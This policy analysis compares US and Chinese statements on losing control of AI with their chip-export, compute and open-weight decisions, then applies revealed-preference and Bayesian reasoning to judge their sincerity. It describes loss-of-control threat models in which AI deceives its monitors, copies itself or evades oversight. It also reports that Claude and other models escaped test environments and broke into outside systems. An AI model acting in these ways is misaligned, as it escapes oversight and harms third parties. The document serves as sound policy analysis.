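# What the United States and China say about losing control of AI, and what they do about chips, computing power and open weights

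## The basics of loss of control, chips, compute and open weights

On 17 July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called on his listeners to "encourage open source" and said that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as artificial intelligence advances. In AI, open source usually means that a developer publishes a finished model for anyone to download. Once it is published, nobody, including the Chinese government, can take it back. The US government has also said that humans must keep control of advanced AI, and in the same period it licensed AI chips for sale to China and sped up the building of data centres at home.

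Whether actions like these contradict what the two countries say depends partly on what people would lose control of, and on how chips, data centers and downloadable model weights could make that loss more or less likely.

### What "loss of control" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need certain capabilities, such as the ability to deceive the people who monitor it or copy itself to other machines. It would also need a propensity to use them, which could come from training that instilled the wrong goals (called "misalignment") or from a person who told it to escape control. And someone would have to give it the opportunity, for instance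 by providing internet access and permission to run code or spend money. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think the scenario is implausible, while others think it could plausibly result even in human extinction.

Some definitions of loss of control do not require it to be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader and includes a system that deviates from the rules its operators set. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions, found no consensus and proposed a scale. At the bottom are "deviations",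 which do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with human extinction. In most definitions, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

Misuse is a different problem from loss of control. In most misuse, an AI system does what its user wants. A criminal who has a model write malware, for example, is in full control of the model, and the problem is the criminal. The two can overlap, since a person might deliberately release a system from human control.

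Accidents are harder to separate from loss of control. If an AI agent deletes the wrong database and its operator halts it and restores a backup, that is only an accident. It becomes loss of control if the operator tries to halt the agent and fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes a category of accidental loss of control, which involves no hostile machine. For example, groups of AI agents might interact faster than people can intervene, or a society might come to depend on AI so heavily that it could not agree to switch it off. The paper recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidental cases and an escalating response when a system is working against its overseers.

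A state's political control over technology is easy to confuse with human control over machines, especially in Chinese documents. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, traces how the use of the word "controllable" has changed. In the 2010s Chinese officials used it vaguely to mean sovereign control over the technology, and explicit references to losing human control came in the early 2020s. "Loss of control" can also refer to industrial systems malfunctioning. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies adds that "control" can mean cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A government could have political control, cybersecurity, obedient companies and domestic chips, and still have models that no one can reliably stop.

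Official lists group AI risks differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 as dividing them into endogenous, application and derivative risks (roughly, those that arise from the technology itself, its use, or its wider effects). The International AI Safety Report divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses loss of control under malfunctions.

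### Chips, training runs and weights

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. During a training run, computers feed the model trillions of fragments of text called tokens, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on curated examples and human feedback, which produces much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

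Most of the arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics that do many simple calculations at once. A data centre holds thousands of them, with the power, cooling and fast network connections they need to work together on one model. After training, the same kind of chip runs the model for its users, which is called inference. The term "compute" covers both training and inference.

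Developers spend this money to produce a model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and let customers use the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. The term covers less than "open source", since most developers of open-weight models don't release the training data and code.

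### The arithmetic of a training run

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate, which *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on distributed training, takes from earlier work, is six operations per parameter per token. By that rule a model that uses a trillion parameters on every token, and trains on about 17 trillion tokens, needs roughly 10^26 FLOP. How long that takes depends on the hardware:

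**operations per second = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation**

**training time = total operations ÷ operations per second**

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak performance that chips deliver in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and because software adds overhead. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on clusters of Nvidia H100 chips. An older paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), took 30% as a reasonable baseline, while DES-LOC cites systems that reached 50%. A fair working figure is therefore 40%.

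Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. That is close to Nvidia's 16-bit rating for the H200, the main product in the 2025–2026 dispute over sales to China. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in China's draft export controls of October 2026.

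The terms multiply, so a developer can make up for a shortfall in one by increasing another. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 of these chips. A developer with chips half as fast could buy twice as many, although the extra traffic between chips in a bigger cluster tends to lower utilisation. At 30% utilisation, the original cluster would need about 386 days.

Regulators use this kind of calculation too. The European Commission (2025) included a hardware-based approach to estimating training compute in its guidelines for general-purpose models. But the calculation covers only a single training run, not the experiments before it or the inference after it. It also doesn't account for better algorithms, which can produce the same ability with fewer operations. The number of chips therefore limits how much training their owner can do in a given time, but it is a much poorer guide to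 how capable, or how controllable, the resulting model will be.

### How each lever could raise or lower the risk

A government has at least three ways to act. It can allow or block chip exports, encourage or restrain the building of computing capacity at home, and permit or forbid the release of weights. Each affects the risk of losing control only indirectly, through steps that people dispute, and each has defenders who think it makes the world safer.

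**Chip exports** could raise the risk of losing control of AI in two ways. First, with more chips, developers in the buyer's country can train larger models, or train the same ones sooner, and may reach dangerous capabilities before anyone knows how to supervise them. This assumes that a shortage of chips is what holds them back. Second, if the buyer's companies draw closer to the seller's, both sides have more reason to hurry. The International AI Safety Report warns that those who deploy AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push AI systems into higher-stakes settings with wider permissions. This second argument assumes that a closer race makes developers less careful, which is plausible but difficult to measure.

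Defenders of chip sales reply that a seller has some leverage over a buyer who depends on foreign chips, while a ban pushes that buyer to build an industry that outsiders cannot influence. The hardware itself could in principle help. The International AI Safety Report lists mechanisms that check what computations a chip is running and for whom, though they cannot catch every kind of threat and some need specialised hardware. But leverage lowers the risk of losing control only if the seller uses it for that purpose, and a licence with no safety conditions does not.

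Tighter export controls on chips might give Chinese developers one more reason to release models openly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their users while also training their next models. Publishing the weights lets others supply the hardware.

More **domestic compute** likewise lets a country's own companies do larger training runs and put more copies of AI agents to work, including on AI research itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats using AI for AI research as a loss-of-control problem in its own right. Developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of safety work and oversight, so somebody has to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy. Much of this happens inside companies before any product reaches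 the public, and the Singapore document calls for infrastructure that would make outside authorities aware of it.

Supporters on the other side argue that a data centre at home is subject to domestic law, so officials can inspect it or order it to stop, which they cannot do abroad. They also argue that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down when a model looks dangerous without falling behind. Safety work needs compute too. For example, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs use extra computing power every time the model runs. A large stock of chips makes all of this possible but does not guarantee it. The same chips can be used to train the next model, and a lead reduces the risk only if those who hold it are willing to give up some of it by slowing down.

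**The release of weights** has a well-documented connection to misuse. Users can fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't see or prevent this. The connection to loss of control is much less certain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) deliberately omits loss of control from its list of risks that openness makes worse, citing "no substantial evidence" that open release increases this risk compared with proprietary release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes its own models and so has an interest in this conclusion. However, it includes a promise to add the risk if evidence appears, and it keeps loss of control among the "red lines" that should affect release decisions.

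It could still happen in several ways. Tse and colleagues themselves report that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training without anyone intending it, which can affect the model's propensity. Anyone who runs the model also decides what it may access, which affects its opportunity. The International AI Safety Report adds that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring. The host of a closed model could fix or withdraw it everywhere at once if such a flaw were found, but a fix to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it.

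Advocates of openness point out that some research on how models work internally and how to align them requires access to the weights. Publishing the weights lets universities, regulators and rival companies look for faults that the developer missed or did not mention. It also spreads power beyond a handful of firms and governments. Some of these benefits bear directly on keeping control. How they compare with the risks depends on the model. The usual test is "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and technologies already pose. The International AI Safety Report notes that a series of releases can each pass this test but together add a great deal of risk.

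Open-weight models still need chips to run. Webster notes that the most capable ones can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so for now relatively few people can make full use of them.

### What a government can take back

Governments can reverse some of these decisions more fully than others. Revoking an export licence stops further shipments, but chips that have already arrived keep working, as does any model their owner has trained on them. On the figures above, a government that allowed the export of 10,000 chips and changed its mind a year later would be too late to prevent a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Data centres are expensive to build and take a long time to recover their cost, which creates pressure to keep them in use, but the host government can order the operator to halt a training run or cut the power.

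Neither remedy works once weights are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it, alter it and pass it on. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, but can't undo a release. As Webster points out, Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models. It has no comparable way to withdraw the ones that people around the world have already downloaded.

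## What Washington and Beijing have said about losing control of AI

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in England. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration created no obligations, but it is one of the few texts on the subject that both governments have signed.

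Since then China's president has taken up the subject personally, while the US government has moved from a legal definition of the problem to a voluntary agreement with companies. Officials on both sides also use the word "control" to mean several different things, so it helps to know who made each statement, and in what kind of document, before interpreting it.

### China's statements, 2021 to 2026

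China's standard phrase on the subject, "always under human control", predates the Bletchley summit. In September 2021 a committee of experts that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*. The norms call for AI to stay under human control at all times and give people the right to suspend an AI system whenever they choose. Sheehan believes this was the phrase's first appearance. The norms rank low among official documents because they were only a committee's advice, which nobody had to follow.

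Two years later, in October 2023, Xi himself announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement to other governments that contains the phrase. Officials have kept repeating the phrase in later documents.

Xi has also raised the subject with the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party. The Politburo holds regular study sessions, and outsiders normally see only a summary of what Xi said. According to the official summary of the April 2025 session, he said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He asked for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable.

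A national standards committee has described the risk of losing control of AI more specifically than Xi has in his published remarks. In September 2025 it published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide to risks and countermeasures. The first version, published a year earlier, listed the possibility that AI systems would acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0 kept that risk and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In the passage that Sheehan quotes, the AI Safety Governance Framework warns that misuse could lead to "even catastrophic risks".

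Xi's tone changed in 2026. In January he warned the Politburo about loss of control, although Rebecca Arcesati points out in DigiChina's forum that he was discussing future technologies in general. On 8 July, in an otherwise upbeat speech to the country's scientists, he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". The consultancy Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), described the change as one from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

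Nine days later Xi gave his speech in Shanghai. In the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), safety is the second of four main points. Xi asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response with two separate aims, to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, which Sheehan reads as criticism of the United States.

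The call to forestall loss of control came near the end. Arcesati describes it as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, and Xi made it publicly, to a foreign audience. The official English version loses some of the sentence's logic. In the more literal translation Sheehan provides, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against losing control of it. Just before this, Xi quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to circumstances, and Sheehan suspects he was leaving room to change course.

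Sheehan says a sentence in a speech matters because officials and researchers throughout the Chinese system will cite it in regulatory fights and grant applications. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group also finds the placement significant. She writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it dutifully among other governance topics.

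Xi used the phrase again in his meetings with President Donald Trump that autumn. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for closer coordination to the same end, the Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

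China's statements about losing control of AI did not amount to support for slowing its development. In September 2026, the Foreign Ministry rejected calls for a slowdown. Xi had earlier compared AI, in Shanghai, to a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability.

### American statements, 2023 to 2026

The most precise American text on losing control of AI is President Joe Biden's executive order, which he signed two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order gave three examples of how a powerful general-purpose model could threaten security. Two were misuse: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, and enabling serious cyberattacks. The third was a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order also required developers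 to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the same figure that China chose for its draft export controls three years later.

President Trump's AI Action Plan, of July 2025, is mainly about winning the AI race, but it includes a short section on research into interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is to lead the programme with the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and the National Science Foundation. Among researchers, "AI control" usually means methods that keep a system safe even if it tries to get around its overseers. The plan gives a more practical reason for the research: nobody fully understands how the most advanced models work, which makes it hard to rely on them in defence or other work where lives are at stake.

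Events in the summer of 2026 then drew more political attention to the subject. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for all AI, because "artificial" sounds to him like "fake". He ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day, so American officials who refer to SI may mean ordinary chatbots.

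The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
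2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the Accord has no legal force, and only acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were now taking responsibility.

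Trump has both opposed restrictions on AI and voiced concern about it, sometimes within a few minutes. Before Xi's visit in September he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Two days after their meeting he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. According to VOA, he also said there that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

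He went further in interviews that week. In the Epoch Times article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, Frudd (2026) quotes him telling Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Trump's statements can be reconciled if he objects to heavy or foreign rules but accepts light American ones. But he has not said what the light rules would contain, or which "bad elements" they would address.

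His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has used the clearest recent language. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected American and Chinese officials to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also reports his warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He was speaking from prepared remarks a week before travelling to China, so the wording was presumably deliberate.

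### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In the dialogue, officials would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The wording comes from a White House fact sheet that The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both steps in its own eight-point summary.

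Washington and Beijing could not quite agree on what to call the subject. The White House announced that the two presidents had settled on "super intelligence". When asked, the Chinese ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The wording matters because a channel for "SI incidents" depends on both sides meaning the same thing by an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify, or what each government would have to tell the other.

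Speakers at the Shanghai conference in July proposed a shared list of AI incident types, with a common reporting format and severity thresholds. Such a list could help settle whether Washington and Beijing would tell each other about incidents they might prefer not to admit. For example, a model might escape from a test environment and break into a company's servers before its developer shuts it down within a day. Alvin Wang Graylin describes the proposal in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports for the Asia Society. It was based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which worked even though neither side trusted the other. The September announcements included nothing similar.

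Trump also limited what the dialogue could cover. He told reporters after the September summit that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". That fits poorly with Bessent's hope of exchanging test methods, but the two could be compatible, since officials can explain how they test a model without handing it over.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had talked about SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". The quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary of the interview, but Trump spoke similarly of "joint guardrails" at the White House the next day. Euronews put more weight on the two men's disagreement in *Trump rejects global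 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On the day of the meeting, Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that the two sides had yet to define how the incident channel would work.

The most concrete result was an oral agreement about weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, lists this among what he considered the trip's main achievements. But VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), as of 28 November neither government had explained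 how it would work.

Bessent's first sentence applies to any military decision, but his second applies only to major ones, which leaves out, for example, a drone that picks its own target in a minor clash. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In November 2024 Xi and Biden had reached a narrower understanding, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that one in writing.

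### What Chinese officials mean by control

Chinese officials use "control" in several senses. Sheehan treats "always under human control" as the standard phrase for human control over AI in the broad sense. "Loss of control" is more ambiguous because it can also refer to industrial malfunctions.

The industrial reading does not fit the Shanghai speech very well. Xi was talking about the pace of AI as a whole and went on to say that human wisdom should always guide its development, so a warning about faulty factory equipment would be out of place. Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems misbehaving. She sees a further clue in his distinction between "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, and "secondary" risks, which follow from its use. She still doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the way AI safety researchers do.

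Her doubt rests partly on an essay that appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, the day before the speech. If the essay reflects the leadership's view, she writes, the party is moving towards a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. This idea is close to the concern that people could accidentally lose control by depending too heavily on AI.

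The mechanisms Xi asked for don't settle the question either. They include "emergency response," which doesn't necessarily mean responding to a runaway system. The first Chinese technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with the content that models produce, as Sheehan notes, and to a lesser degree with data, cybersecurity and tampering.

People close to China's regulators told Graylin in Shanghai that in practice "safety" means security and control of information, in particular keeping AI output within the state's content rules. They paid little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. Loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities, and the companies treated safety as a matter of complying with the rules. Graylin concludes that Chinese regulators are unlikely to accept foreign proposals about loss of control and would be more receptive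 to proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists.

Paul Triolo, a second contributor to the Asia Society collection, attended the same conference and was more impressed. He agrees that the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, has usually referred to public order and social stability, but believes this is beginning to change. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo describes a growing network of institutes that test advanced models. Some, such as the group led by the scientist Zeng Yi in Beijing, work directly on autonomous agents and catastrophic risk.

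The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin mostly describes regulators and companies while Triolo mostly describes researchers. Both rely heavily on private conversations at one conference, where people had reasons to please a foreign visitor or complain to one. Triolo's account is more hopeful, but he also gives the main reason to be cautious about it. He found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which may be the most capable of the Chinese testing bodies, has any legal power to demand access to a company's model before release. The people in China who worry most about losing control of AI therefore apparently cannot stop a release.

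Lu adds a possible motive for the new language. When Chinese models were well behind, Beijing could treat the dangers of frontier AI as other countries' problem. Now that they have nearly caught up, it gains credibility abroad by showing that it takes those dangers seriously. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". A government could be both worried and keen to look responsible, and we can't tell from the wording alone how much each motive matters.

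### What American officials mean by control

American uses of "control" vary as much as Chinese ones. When Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed anything to "control or stifle" super intelligence, he meant government control of companies, which he saw as a threat. In the Action Plan, control is a technical property that would make AI dependable enough for the armed forces. In Bessent's speech, it means that human judgement has to stay "in command".

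Most of the dangers that American officials name are forms of misuse. The Accord lists cyber, biological and chemical risks. Bessent told CNBC that attacks using AI came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. In this view, the danger is an enemy with a powerful tool. The view fits poorly with the Accord, which the president had signed less than two months earlier, after American companies disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems.

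The clause about those break-ins is the closest current American policy comes to addressing loss of control. A model that hacks a system "in unintended ways" is acting outside human direction, which is half of what most definitions require. A model whose alignment has failed is also acting outside human direction, and the Accord explicitly asks companies to monitor alignment. Some of this could still be ordinary computer security. A badly configured test that lets a model onto the internet is partly a human mistake, and a company might satisfy the clause by sealing its test environments better, without asking why the model behaved as it did.

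The Accord leaves out the other half of the definition, in which people try to correct or stop the system and cannot. It assumes that a company can fix any problem it finds. Biden's order had covered at least part of that gap by including models that deceive their overseers, who may not know they need to stop such a model.

Americans who speak more bluntly tend to be outside the administration. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. VOA reported that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The senators' bill that defines loss of control is another example. None of these states US government policy, but they show that the administration could have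 used stronger language and did not.

### How explicit each government has been

On the two halves of the usual definition of loss of control, the main texts compare as follows:

| Statement | Source and force | Systems acting outside human direction | People unable to correct or stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, *Ethical Norms*, 2021 | Expert committee; advisory | Implied | Addressed through a right to suspend systems |
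| China, Framework 2.0, 2025 | Standards committee; voluntary | Explicit | Explicit, as AI contending with humans for control |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | President; sets priorities for officials | "Loss of control", undefined | "Loss of control", undefined |
| US executive order, 2023 | President; binding until revoked in 2025 | Explicit | Partly, as evasion of oversight |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | White House; guides agencies | Implied by research on control | Implied by research on control |
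| White House Accord, 2026 | President and six companies; voluntary | Explicit, as misalignment and unintended hacking | Absent |
| Bessent in New York, November 2026 | Treasury secretary; a speech | Implied | Implied |

China has voiced the concern more often than the United States, and at a higher level. President Xi Jinping has used the words "loss of control" about AI in public, and he repeated the demand for human control in both of his autumn meetings with Trump. But the clearest Chinese text is a voluntary one from a standards committee, and the most authoritative one does not define its key term. Xi was probably warning about machines that escape human direction, but that is an interpretation of his sentence.

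Trump has said less than Xi about losing control of AI. He has acknowledged that AI needs watching, but hasn't said that people might lose control of it. His administration has funded and publicly backed control research, and its Accord describes one kind of misbehaving model more concretely than anything Xi has said. Still, the official US statement of the problem was sharper in 2023 than it is now. Neither president has publicly described the case that worries safety researchers most, in which people try to shut a system down and can't.

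## When an action counts against a stated concern

A president can easily say that humans should keep control of AI, but chip sales and published model weights have practical consequences. A government that allows them helps more people build AI, which can be evidence that it doesn't really fear losing control of it. Whether it is depends on what effect the government expected, and the action alone doesn't show that.

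### What choices reveal

In economics, "revealed preference" is the idea that people's choices show what they want. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938. If a shopper who could afford either apples or pears buys the apples, an economist can record a preference for apples without asking what the shopper was thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach aimed to remove mental states from the theory by defining preferences by choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that economists can then check only whether the choices are consistent with one another.

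The economist Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that an observer cannot learn from behaviour alone what lies behind it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, went further and argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Part of the difficulty is that preferences are not the only influence on a choice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* lists three factors that determine it: physical constraints, beliefs and preferences.

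A family might buy a house on a flood plain because they don't mind floods much, because they believe the river will stay within its banks, or because they can't afford anything else. The purchase is the same in all three cases, so to work out how much the family fears floods, an observer would need to know what they believe about the river and which other houses they could have bought.

A government that licenses a chip sale may care little about losing control of AI. It may also care a great deal but believe that this particular sale makes almost no difference, or it may think it has no better option because the buyer would get similar chips elsewhere. Critics who infer indifference from the sale first have to rule out the other two explanations.

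### The marginal-risk rule

Suppose that a government weighs costs against benefits. It will then take an action when:

**benefit of the action > added probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe**

This condition is easy to meet, as an example shows. The numbers here and in the rest of this section are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. Suppose the government counts losing control of AI as a loss of 1,000, in whatever units it uses, and puts the total probability at 10%. The expected loss is then 100. A chip sale would earn 5 and raise the probability from 10% to 10.1%, which adds 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to the expected loss. The earnings exceed the added loss, so the sale goes ahead, even though the government fears a total expected loss twenty times as large as those earnings.

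An observer can also work backwards from a sale to what the government believes about the risk. If the benefit is 5 and the loss is 1,000, a government that sells must believe that the sale adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the risk. The sale doesn't show how high the government thinks the total risk is, because it would make the same sale whether it thought the total was 1% or 50%.

It is therefore very hard for a single sale to contradict a general statement about the dangers of AI, and much easier for it to contradict a specific one. If the government had said that this sale would add a full percentage point to the risk, the expected loss would be 10, twice the benefit, and by its own account it should have refused the sale. Washington and Beijing have mostly made general statements.

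The rule has several limits when applied to real governments:

- Observers rarely know the benefit. If the sale were worth 50, perhaps because it secured a trade deal, the government could believe that it added almost 5 percentage points and still go ahead.
- The loss that enters the calculation is the loss the government cares about. Leaders who give little weight to harm abroad, or to harm after they leave office, will behave as if the loss were smaller. The observer can therefore put a limit only on the added probability and the loss multiplied together.
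- A government may believe that the action reduces the risk, for instance because chip sales give it leverage over the buyer. It then has no added risk to set against the benefit.
- Small risks may not simply add up. If twenty sales together make possible a training run that no single sale would, a government that counts 0.1 percentage points for each sale will miss most of the danger. That would be a mistake, but it would not show that the concern was false.

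Rivalry can shrink the perceived marginal risk too, since in a two-state race each side may expect the other to go ahead regardless.

### How far an action should change an observer's mind

The marginal-risk rule shows whether an action is compatible with a concern. Many actions are compatible with a concern and still make it somewhat harder to believe in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to measure by how much. It compares how likely the action is from a government that sincerely holds the concern with how likely it is from one that does not:

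**new odds of sincerity = old odds × (chance that a concerned government acts ÷ chance that an unconcerned government acts)**

Suppose an observer starts with a 50% belief that the government is sincere. The observer thinks a concerned government would make the sale with probability 0.8, since the benefit is large and the added risk is small, and an unconcerned one would do so with probability 0.95. When the sale goes ahead, the observer's belief in sincerity falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%. The sale is therefore very weak evidence against sincerity. Someone who started at 80% would end at about 77%.

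A refusal would be far more informative. With the same numbers, a concerned government refuses with probability 0.2 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.05, so a refusal would raise the probability that the concern is sincere from 50% to 80%. An unexpected restriction can therefore deserve more weight than several expected sales.

People who disagree about a government's sincerity usually disagree about how likely a government truly afraid of losing control would be to make the sale. A critic might put that probability at only 20%, in which case the same sale lowers the critic's belief in sincerity from 50% to 17%. To settle the dispute, the two sides would have to argue about how much the sale adds to the risk and what the government could have done instead.

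An observer can also easily count the same evidence more than once. If six actions each had likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.95, and were independent, they would reduce belief from 50% to about 26%. But one government's policies are seldom independent. If all six follow from a single decision to put economic growth first, an observer who has learned of that decision from the first few will learn little more from the rest.

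### Cheap talk

The same test applies to statements. A government that doesn't care about losing control of AI can promise to keep it "under human control" almost as easily as one that does. The two are therefore about equally likely to make the promise, so it is only weak evidence of concern. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it requires no sacrifice.

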